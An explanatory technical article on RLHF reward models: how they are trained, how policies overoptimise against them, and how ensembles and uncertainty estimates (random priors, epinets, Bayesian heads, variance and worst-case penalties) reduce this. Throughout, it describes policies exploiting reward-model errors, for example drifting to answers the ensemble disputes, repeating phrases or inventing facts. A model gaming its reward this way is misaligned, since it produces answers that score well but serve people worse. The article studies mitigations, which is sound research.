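# Reward model ensembles and uncertainty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

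## How a reward model is trained and why its errors matter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether a summary is faithful or a reply is helpful. People compare answers, and a second neural network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices. Further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version November 2026) describes RLHF as now one stage among several in the training that follows pretraining.

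The reward model scores answers in place of people, and some of its scores are wrong, but its developers don't know which ones. A reward model ensemble is a set of reward models that do the same job. When their scores for the same answer are far apart, at least some of them must be wrong, so disagreement is a possible sign of error. Researchers differ on how reliable this sign is and how to use it.

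### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which here is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Training starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy.

The first step is to collect comparisons. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts in their reward-model data yielded far more than 33,000 comparisons.

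The second step is to fit the reward model. Developers take a fine-tuned language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. To link scores to choices they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that it wins a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. With exp(r) as the strength, this becomes

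P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = s(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance. A lead of one point gives 73 per cent, a lead of two points 88 per cent. If y₁ is the answer that the labeller chose, the training loss for the pair is

loss = −log s(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

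and training lowers its average over all pairs. A one-point lead for the chosen answer costs 0.31, and a one-point lead for the rejected answer costs 1.31.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

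The third step is to optimise the policy. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The usual algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works by many small updates. The objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

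Here E is the average over prompts x from the training set and over answers y that π generates for them, r is the reward model's score, and π₀ is the reference policy. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference policy, is the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under π₀. The developers set the weight β, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. In practice, they subtract β · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] from the reward of each answer.

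Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for this KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy from writing answers too unlike those the reward model was trained on. The second reason assumes that the reward model's scores become less reliable away from its training data, which is the underlying problem.

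### Best-of-n

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy at all. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. This too shifts the distribution of answers, and the usual figure for the shift is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. For n = 16 it comes to 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. Put differently, the answers that best-of-16 returns are on (geometric) average some six times as probable under best-of-16 as under the reference policy.

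To derive the formula, let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density is log n − (n − 1)/n. This assumes a continuum of possible answers in which none comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that in general the formula is only an upper bound. With just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The difference hardly matters for long texts. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.0005 nats for n = 16 and δ of one in a million.

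The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching a large divergence takes many samples. It is about 6 nats with 1,000 samples and about 10 with 60,000.

### Overoptimisation

Optimising a policy hard enough against a reward model eventually lowers the true quality of its answers, even as their reward score keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns more reward on new prompts too, but the reward is an imperfect measure of quality.

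Stiennon and colleagues saw the effect with human judges in 2020. They trained summarisation policies with KL penalties of different strengths and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

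Mapping such a curve properly takes a great many human labels. To avoid collecting them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using best-of-n and PPO, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

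The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start, two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how much the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

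These curves were fitted to data without a theoretical derivation. The one for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the origin, so Gao and colleagues did not expect it to hold there. But they chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, and more training data also gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL values are not directly comparable between the two methods. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold score depended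 on the KL distance reached, whether or not a penalty was used. Gao and colleagues warned that the penalty result might be sensitive to the training settings.

Part of the loss in quality comes from selecting answers on noise. Suppose the gold score and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, and the proxy score is their sum. The expected gold score of an answer is then its proxy score times Var(gold)/[Var(gold) + Var(noise)]. If the two variances are equal, the expected gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. It still keeps rising, so noise of this kind cannot by itself make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers leaving the region that the training data covered. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, a reward model may have learned that longer is always better, and optimisation will push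 the policy to lengths at which this is no longer true.

The experiment's results are less certain to hold for human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges that a gold reward model leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want, and that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. The gold and proxy models all came from the GPT-3 family, and if they shared mistakes that people would not make, the experiment understates the problem.

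Other studies have found the same basic pattern. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it with openly available models. They also flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. So the problem comes from optimising hard on a limited set of comparisons, rather than from the reward model itself.

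Gao and colleagues gave no clean formula for the limit on achievable gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, in which the gain grows like the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M explained between 95 and 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, though plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. By their account, the allowed KL should grow in step with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. They reselected answers from a fixed pool rather than training a policy, and they have not yet tested the formula with human labels.

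Collecting new labels during optimisation may improve results. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve that splitting the optimisation into m rounds, and training a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each, would raise the final gold score by b·d·log m. They did not run the experiment, and the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances from each round can be added together.

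### What a single score leaves out

A limit on KL divergence restrains the policy equally in every direction, regardless of which answers the reward model misjudges. Identifying those answers requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. This uncertainty has two kinds.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more labels would reduce it. More than 96 per cent of the InstructGPT dataset was in English. A reward model trained on it has little basis for scoring an answer in Welsh, and a few thousand comparisons of Welsh answers would help considerably.

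Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain however many labels were collected. The contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness, but much of it does not. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) observes that such comparisons have no unambiguous right answer, and that labellers who understand the task in the same way and try to be consistent still differ, especially on pairs of similar answers. If half of all readers prefer the blunter of two replies, asking a thousand more readers will give a more precise estimate of the split but will not remove it.

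The score r(x, y) represents neither kind of uncertainty. If two answers have equal scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The training data may have held hundreds of similar pairs on which labellers split evenly, or it may have held nothing similar and the scores came out equal by accident. More labels would be useless in the first case and are exactly what is missing in the second, but the output is identical in both. The difference between two scores does at least imply a forecast of how labellers would divide, but a single score does not, and the policy's training receives only one score per answer.

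Training the same reward model repeatedly shows that the missing information matters in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. Their accuracies on held-out comparisons from the training distribution were nearly the same, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time, on both summarisation and dialogue. The labels had not determined which answer was best, and neither model's scores indicated this.

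An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it is reliable. The standard test of reliability is calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a reward model is calibrated, labellers choose the first answer in about 70 per cent of the pairs where the model gives it a 70 per cent chance of being chosen.

Coste and colleagues argue that developers who have a usable estimate of epistemic uncertainty, from an ensemble or another source, should subtract it from the reward, so that the policy has little to gain from answers whose scores are in doubt. Another view is that developers should use the estimate to choose which answers people compare, because a human comparison improves the reward model most where it is most uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, lists a growing body of work that chooses answers this way.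 A third view is that developers should do without the estimate and rely on the KL penalty, which requires no extra reward models and which, by Lambert's account, most RLHF implementations use as of 2026. Eisenstein and colleagues object that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors and that it also holds the policy back where the scores are right.

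## How an ensemble is built and how its spread is measured

Two reward models trained in exactly the same way give identical scores, so their agreement is no evidence that the scores are correct. The members of an ensemble therefore have to differ in their pretraining, random seed, data or a small set of added weights. Sharing more of the network between members reduces the compute and memory the ensemble needs, but leaves fewer ways for their scores to differ.

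### Separate networks

The most expensive method is to pretrain every member from scratch. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with Google's T5 language model at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They ran the pretraining five times at each size and changed only the random seed. The seed determined the starting weights and, because no run got through the whole corpus once, which text the model saw. The members still share an architecture, a source of text and, later, the same human comparisons. The added diversity improves results, but few developers could afford five pretraining runs of a large model. All 15 pretrained models are public, so anyone can build small ensembles of this kind.

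Most ensembles start from a single pretrained model and vary the seed only in fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models this way, with identical data and settings. The seed determines the random starting weights of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training comparisons. Training adjusts the whole network, so the members end up with different weights at every layer, but they all build on the same language pretraining. An ensemble of k models requires k fine-tuning runs, and all k models must stay in memory and score every answer while the policy trains.

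A builder can also give each member different data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) randomly assigned each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each member, with equal probability, and kept the weights fixed throughout training. Each member therefore learned from about half the comparisons, and any two members shared about a quarter of the full dataset. A misleading comparison affects only about half the ensemble. This method is a variant of the bootstrap, a statistical technique for estimating how much a result would have changed if the data had come out differently. However, a reward model trained on fewer comparisons does worse on held-out ones, so Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data.

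### Members that share a network

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the correction is a product BA of two thin matrices, and the network uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 16 holds 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many. An ensemble can consist of one frozen network and several sets of corrections. *RewardUQ* uses eight, each with its own output layer. This saves a lot of memory but much less computing time, because the corrections act inside the network and each member needs its own pass through it. *RewardUQ* tested the method only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation it requires.

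Sharing the whole network takes even less compute. Each member has only its own head, a small piece that turns the network's final features into a score, so one pass through the network serves every member. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three linear heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter network and trained the heads and network together. Policies trained against this model reached gold scores similar to those from three separate reward models. The shared model needed one pass over the comparisons, while the separate models needed three each. *RewardUQ* freezes the network and trains only its 20 heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units.

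Heads on a frozen network can easily become too alike. With linear heads, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, so it has no separate local minima. Given enough comparisons, heads with different starting weights converge on the same weights and then agree about every answer, including answers unlike anything in the data. Hidden layers allow heads to settle on different weights, but do not guarantee that they will disagree usefully. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a loss term that penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting weights.

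### Random prior functions

Another way to preserve the differences is to build them into the output. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each member two networks and added their outputs:

score from member i = trained network i + fixed network i.

The fixed network has random weights that never change. Training adjusts the other one so that the sum fits the data.

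Suppose the comparisons imply a score of 1.0 for a familiar kind of answer in English, and the fixed networks of two members output 0.8 and −0.6 for it. Training brings the trained networks' outputs to 0.2 and 1.6, so both sums are 1.0. For an answer in Welsh, where the members have no comparisons to learn from, the fixed networks might output 1.1 and −0.4. The trained networks have not learned to offset these values and might output 0.3 and 0.9, giving sums of 1.4 and 0.5. The size of this spread depends on how the trained networks generalise. If the correction learned on English answers carries over to Welsh ones, the spread will be small there too, with no data to justify it.

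Random starting weights also make members differ, but training can overwrite them, whereas the fixed network does not change. For linear models with normally distributed noise, fitting the sum of a fixed random model and a trainable one to a randomly perturbed copy of the data, with a suitable penalty on large weights, gives an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of models that remain plausible given the data. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

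The same paper compared this method with pulling weights towards their starting values, which takes less computation. In the test, an agent had to make up to 60 correct moves in a row, each carrying a small penalty, before it received any reward. For an agent that explores at random, each added move doubles the number of attempts needed. Ensembles of 20 with fixed networks solved the long versions, but ensembles without them did not scale, and pulling the weights towards their starting values helped little or not at all. The networks were tiny and the task artificial, so the result is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for any particular reward model.

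*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) generalised ensembles. An epistemic neural network takes a random input alongside the ordinary one, and how much its output varies with the random input shows its epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble is one example, in which the random input selects the member that produces the output.

An epistemic neural network can therefore distinguish disagreement among labellers from a lack of data, which a single forecast of 50 per cent cannot do. If labellers are evenly split between two answers, the network should give the first a 50 per cent chance for every value of the random input, and so predict a probability of 0.25 that two labellers both choose it. If data are lacking, half the values may give the first answer a chance of nearly 100 per cent and the other half nearly 0. The average is still 50 per cent, but the probability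 that both labellers choose the first answer is now close to 0.5, because for any given value they almost certainly make the same choice.

Osband, Wen and colleagues also proposed a version that needs less compute, the epinet. This small network takes the large network's final features and a random vector as input, and its output is added to the large network's. It has a trained part and a fixed random part, as above, and training it does not change the large network. Any number of draws requires only one pass through the large network. In image classification, a network with an epinet predicted several labels jointly better than an ensemble of 100 networks did, with fewer total parameters than two of those networks. Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, attached an epinet to the language model BERT. Asghari, Chute and colleagues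 (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, went back to explicit ensemble members for their reward model, with 100 pairs of fixed and trained heads on one shared network.

### Spread from a single model

Monte Carlo dropout is one of two methods that produce a spread without training separate members. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, scores the same answer many times with different units switched off, and takes the standard deviation of the scores as the spread. *RewardUQ* uses 20 random selections of units, applied just before the final layer.

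Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer objected that the spread from this method need not shrink as evidence accumulates, although epistemic uncertainty should. Training minimises the average loss, which stays the same if every comparison is copied a thousand times, so the weights and the spread stay the same too. The three authors concede that this example is somewhat contrived. Later variants tune the dropout rate to the data, but in the standard method the developer sets it by hand.

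The Bayesian linear head does respond to the amount of data. Let z be the list of features that the network computes for a prompt and answer. The head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. Instead of a single best set of weights, the method keeps a normal distribution of plausible ones, centred on the best fit. The resulting standard deviation of the score is

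u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The matrix H measures how much evidence there is about each direction in the space of features. Each comparison in the training data adds evidence along the direction in which its two answers differ, and the prior adds a little in every direction. The formula squares the component of z in each direction, divides it by the evidence there, sums over directions and takes the square root. If the comparisons contribute 99 units of evidence along some direction and the prior contributes 1, an answer whose features lie along that direction has a u of one tenth of their length. If the comparisons contribute no evidence there, u equals the full length. Quadrupling the number of comparisons of the same kind roughly halves u wherever the data contribute much more evidence than the prior.

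In the full formula, a comparison has the most weight when the model scores the two answers equally, and about a hundredth of that weight when their scores differ by six points. *RewardUQ* weights all comparisons equally so that new ones can be added to H without recalculating the whole sum. As a result, u depends on which answers people compared but not on which they chose. The calculation also treats the network's features as fixed, so two answers with identical features get the same u, however different they look to a reader.

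### Why scores need centring

For an ensemble with scores r₁, …, r_k for one answer and mean score m, the usual measure of spread is the standard deviation

σ = √[((r₁ − m)² + … + (r_k − m)²)/k].

Coste and colleagues use the variance, σ². *RewardUQ* divides by k − 1 instead of k, which makes σ about 12 per cent larger with five members and 41 per cent larger with two.

This measure can be badly wrong because the Bradley-Terry loss lets each member add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. Suppose member A scores two answers 2 and 1, and member B scores them 7 and 6. Both give the first answer a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Even if they also agreed on every other comparison, their scores for these answers would still be 5 points apart, so σ would be 2.5 for each answer, or 3.54 by *RewardUQ*'s formula. For small heads, *RewardUQ* draws intervals of two standard deviations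 around the scores, which here would mean the first answer's lead could be anything from −13 to +15 points.

The constants can also change how answers to the same prompt are ranked, because they affect σ more for some answers than for others and can hide real disagreements. If A scores a third answer 3 and B scores it 6, A rates it one point better than the first answer and B one point worse, so the members disagree about it. Its mean score is 4.5, the same as the first answer's, but σ falls from 2.5 to 1.5. A developer who subtracts half the variance from the mean to penalise disputed answers gets 1.4 for the answer on which the members agree and 3.4 for the one on which they don't. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble also fails, because A's score is always the lowest here and the ensemble of two therefore behaves like A alone.

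The remedy is a term in the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss becomes

loss = −log s(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + γ · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where γ is a small positive number. With γ = 0.01, the extra term costs A 0.09 on the original pair and costs B 1.69. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 cost nothing and leave the one-point lead intact, so both members move there. On these centred scales A gives the third answer 1.5 and B gives it −0.5. Subtracting half the variance now leaves the undisputed answer at 0.5 and the disputed one at 0, as intended.

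Eisenstein and colleagues introduced this term, but they print it with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would drive the scores away from zero. *RewardUQ* gives it correctly as part of a loss and calls the step crucial, but its search for the best settings chose γ = 0 for three of the ten base models with small heads. In all three cases it kept the penalty for moving away from the starting weights, which may limit the constants too. The centring term acts only on training prompts, so the constants stay small on a new prompt only if the members have learned to keep them small in general. Reward models trained on absolute ratings of single answers, such as toxicity labels, do not have this problem.

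Measuring the spread of score differences or choice probabilities, rather than raw scores, avoids this problem. A and B both score the first answer one point above the second, so the spread of the score difference is zero, and so is the spread of the choice probability. Gleave and Irving, as well as Asghari and colleagues, measure the spread of the choice probability. The Bayesian head has a similar problem, because H is built from differences between answers and contains no evidence about features that all answers to a prompt share. Replacing z in the formula with the difference between two answers' features removes the problem.

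Score differences and choice probabilities can give different pictures of how much an ensemble disagrees. If two members give an answer leads of 4 and 8 points, the standard deviation of the lead is 2, but the probabilities are 98.2 and 99.97 per cent, and their standard deviation is under one percentage point. If the leads are −1 and 1, their standard deviation is only 1, but the probabilities are 27 and 73 per cent, with a standard deviation of 23 points. The spread of choice probabilities therefore highlights pairs whose winner is in doubt and barely reflects disagreement about the size of a clear win. This makes it useful for deciding which pairs to show to labellers, but less suitable for policy training, because an optimiser that works on scores is sensitive to the size of the win. Both measures also describe pairs, so to judge a single answer the developer must first choose another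 to compare it with.

### Averaging the weights

A developer who wants the benefit of several reward models without running them all can average their weights. Ramé and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *WARM* (weight averaged reward models). They fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model with different settings, then averaged each weight across the models to get a single network. Scoring an answer takes the same amount of compute as with one reward model, however many were averaged.

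Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a network that doesn't work, because the same unit computes different things in each. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are usually close enough for averaging to work, and the averaged model's score is then approximately the mean of their separate scores. Weight averaging therefore rules out members with separate pretraining runs, which are the most diverse kind. Eisenstein and colleagues note that research on weight averaging has covered only members that share their pretraining.

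When Ramé and colleagues corrupted some of the training labels, the averaged model also memorised fewer of the false labels than an ensemble that averaged its members' scores. In their summarisation tests, which used another language model as judge, a policy trained against the averaged model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model.

The averaged network outputs a single score with no spread, so it doesn't show whether the original models' scores for an answer differ. Measuring σ requires keeping and running all the original models, which removes the saving from averaging them.

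Developers of released models have nonetheless adopted weight averaging for reward models. Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 technical report (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback among the sources of reward for the model's reinforcement learning. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes averaging models from runs with different data or settings at several stages of training, including reward modeling.

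## The case for subtracting the spread from the reward

Developers who keep the members of an ensemble separate, instead of averaging their weights, can lower an answer's reward when the members' scores for it are far apart.

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and harder optimisation finds more of the overrated answers. The members of an ensemble are trained on much the same comparisons, so they tend to give familiar answers similar scores. The comparisons provide little information about unfamiliar answers, so if one member overrates such an answer, another may well score it lower. A large spread would then mean that a high score is weak evidence of quality, so the policy should receive a smaller reward for the answer.

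Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, a talk on research at the Indian Institute of Science, illustrated the problem with ten copies of one reward model, initialised and trained separately on the same data. Their scores for an innocuous answer about Superman differed widely. Gopalan advised keeping the policy from moving far in directions where the reward model's scores are uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the stronger claim that policies exploit a reward's errors because developers treat an uncertain reward as the truth. Its method also discounts rewards where human annotators disagreed, so it penalises some uncertainty that more labels would not remove.

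Subtracting the spread doesn't help with an error that every member of the ensemble makes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no one can detect such an error from the members' scores alone.

### Three rules for combining the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to turn the scores r₁, …, r_k for one answer into a single reward. With m for their mean and σ² for their variance, the rules are:

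mean optimisation: reward = m

worst-case optimisation: reward = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

uncertainty-weighted optimisation: reward = m − λσ²

The developer chooses λ, a positive number that sets how much disagreement lowers the reward. Mean optimisation ignores the spread, so one member that badly overrates an answer can raise that answer's reward. Worst-case optimisation overrates an answer only if every member does.

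Suppose five members score two answers to the same prompt, on scales that the developer has already centred.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9, −1.0 | 1.8, 1.9, 1.7, 2.0, 1.6 |
| Mean | 2.16 | 1.80 |
| Lowest score | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| Variance | 2.51 | 0.02 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.91 | 1.79 |

Mean optimisation favours A. The other two rules favour B, because of one dissenting member.

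Whether B is the better choice depends on how often such a dissenter is right. Suppose A is really worth either 2.95, the average of the other four scores, or −1.0, and B is worth 1.80. A is then the better choice unless the dissenter has more than a 29 per cent chance of being right. If all five members are trusted equally, that chance is 20 per cent, which favours A. Supporters of a penalty therefore need a reason to trust the dissenter more than the others. Optimisation provides one, because an answer that scores highest among thousands of candidates is more likely than a typical answer to owe its high scores to error. If the dissenter is nonetheless wrong, the penalty has led the policy to reject a good answer, which is why critics call these rules too cautious.

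The result in the example also depends on λ. For any λ below about 0.145, uncertainty-weighted optimisation favours A as well. The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Doubling all the scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the developer would have to halve λ to keep the same balance. Worst-case optimisation has no λ, but its penalty tends to grow with the number of ensemble members. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

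*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from a single formula and identifies two weaknesses in the variance penalty. First, a large λ can push the reward below every member's score, as it does for answer A once λ exceeds 1.26. Second, five members are too few to estimate a variance well. Even with normally distributed scores, the typical error is about 71 per cent of the true variance.

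### The experiment by Coste and colleagues

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model in place of human judges. Their policy and proxy reward models came from Pythia, an open family of language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm project had trained on human preferences.

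They fine-tuned the policy on 10,000 demonstrations, had it write two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and used the gold model to label the better one. In one version of the experiment, they reversed 25 per cent of the labels. Each ensemble had five members, which picked the labelled winner in 60 to 75 per cent of validation pairs. The researchers optimised against the ensemble using best-of-n, with n up to 12,500 (about 8.4 nats), and separately using 3,000 steps of PPO. For comparison, they optimised against each member on its own and averaged the five results.

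Under best-of-n, all three rules did better than single reward models. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the final gold score was up to about 30 per cent higher with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent higher with noisy ones. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimisation did not overoptimise, but mean optimisation did when the labels were noisy. Even so, the three rules performed similarly. With noisy labels, mean optimisation's answers beat a single reward model's on 57.8 per cent of prompts, against 58.3 per cent for worst-case and 58.2 per cent for uncertainty-weighted optimisation. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging, which needs no penalty for disagreement.

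The penalty made more difference under PPO than under best-of-n. With noisy labels and the largest proxies, policies trained by uncertainty-weighted optimisation won 63.1 per cent of comparisons with single-model policies, and those trained by mean optimisation won 56.2 per cent. With the smallest proxies the figures were 59.0 and 50.8 per cent, so averaging alone was hardly better than one reward model. The standard deviations across the five single models were between three and four points. One likely reason is that best-of-n can only choose among answers the reference policy writes, whereas PPO can move the policy to answers the reference policy would almost never produce.

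Without a penalty, the policy moved towards answers on which the ensemble members disagreed, much as the argument for a penalty predicts. During PPO with clean labels, the variance within the ensemble almost tripled under mean optimisation and rose only slightly under uncertainty-weighted optimisation. With noisy labels it started much higher, then grew about 2.5-fold under mean optimisation but by only about 20 per cent under uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ = 0.1.

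Neither conservative rule fully prevented overoptimisation under PPO by itself. Each did when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight β of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce the quality of the answers. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimisation took a weight of 0.2, which held the policy back so much that its final gold score was considerably lower.

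That comparison makes the ensemble's advantage look larger than it is. A developer with only one reward model doesn't need to prevent overoptimisation completely. Of the weights Coste and colleagues tried, 0.01 gave the best final gold score for a single reward model too, even though some overoptimisation remained. It is fairer to compare final gold scores at that same small weight, where the two conservative rules clearly beat the single model. At larger weights their lead shrank, and sometimes they only matched it.

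The results did not depend on careful tuning. Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth model usually added little. For best-of-n, λ = 0.5 worked best, though most reasonable values did well. The ensembles kept their advantage with 35 per cent of the labels reversed, and remained stable when the researchers extended PPO to 10,000 steps. They also helped at every reward model size and training set size tested, so a developer can combine an ensemble with larger models or more data.

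Choosing the best single reward model in advance would take less compute, but validation loss did not show which one was best. In one group of five, the model with the highest loss showed no overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did.

In one sample, the final policy trained with PPO against a single reward model correctly named the closest airport to Seattle, then repeated over and over that it was a major hub. The policies trained with the two conservative ensemble rules avoided the repetition, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other put it 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. The penalty removed the repetition, which some ensemble members overrated, but it could not prevent invented facts if no member marked them down.

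All these results come from small models, one dataset and an artificial judge. They show that a penalty can work, but they are weaker evidence of how much it would help a large model trained on human labels.

### Reducing the cost

Coste and colleagues consider an ensemble practical because it needs only extra fine-tuning, whereas a larger reward model usually needs its own pretraining. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, object that keeping several reward models in memory is impractical when the models are large. It also forces developers to use smaller reward models, which are more prone to overoptimisation.

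The members of an ensemble can share one network. Ahmed and colleagues gave a single network three heads and used the lowest head's score as the reward, which worked about as well as using three separate models. They also found that taking the lowest score does not make up for poor training. With three separate models, it failed to prevent overoptimisation when each model had made only one pass through the comparisons, but it worked after three passes.

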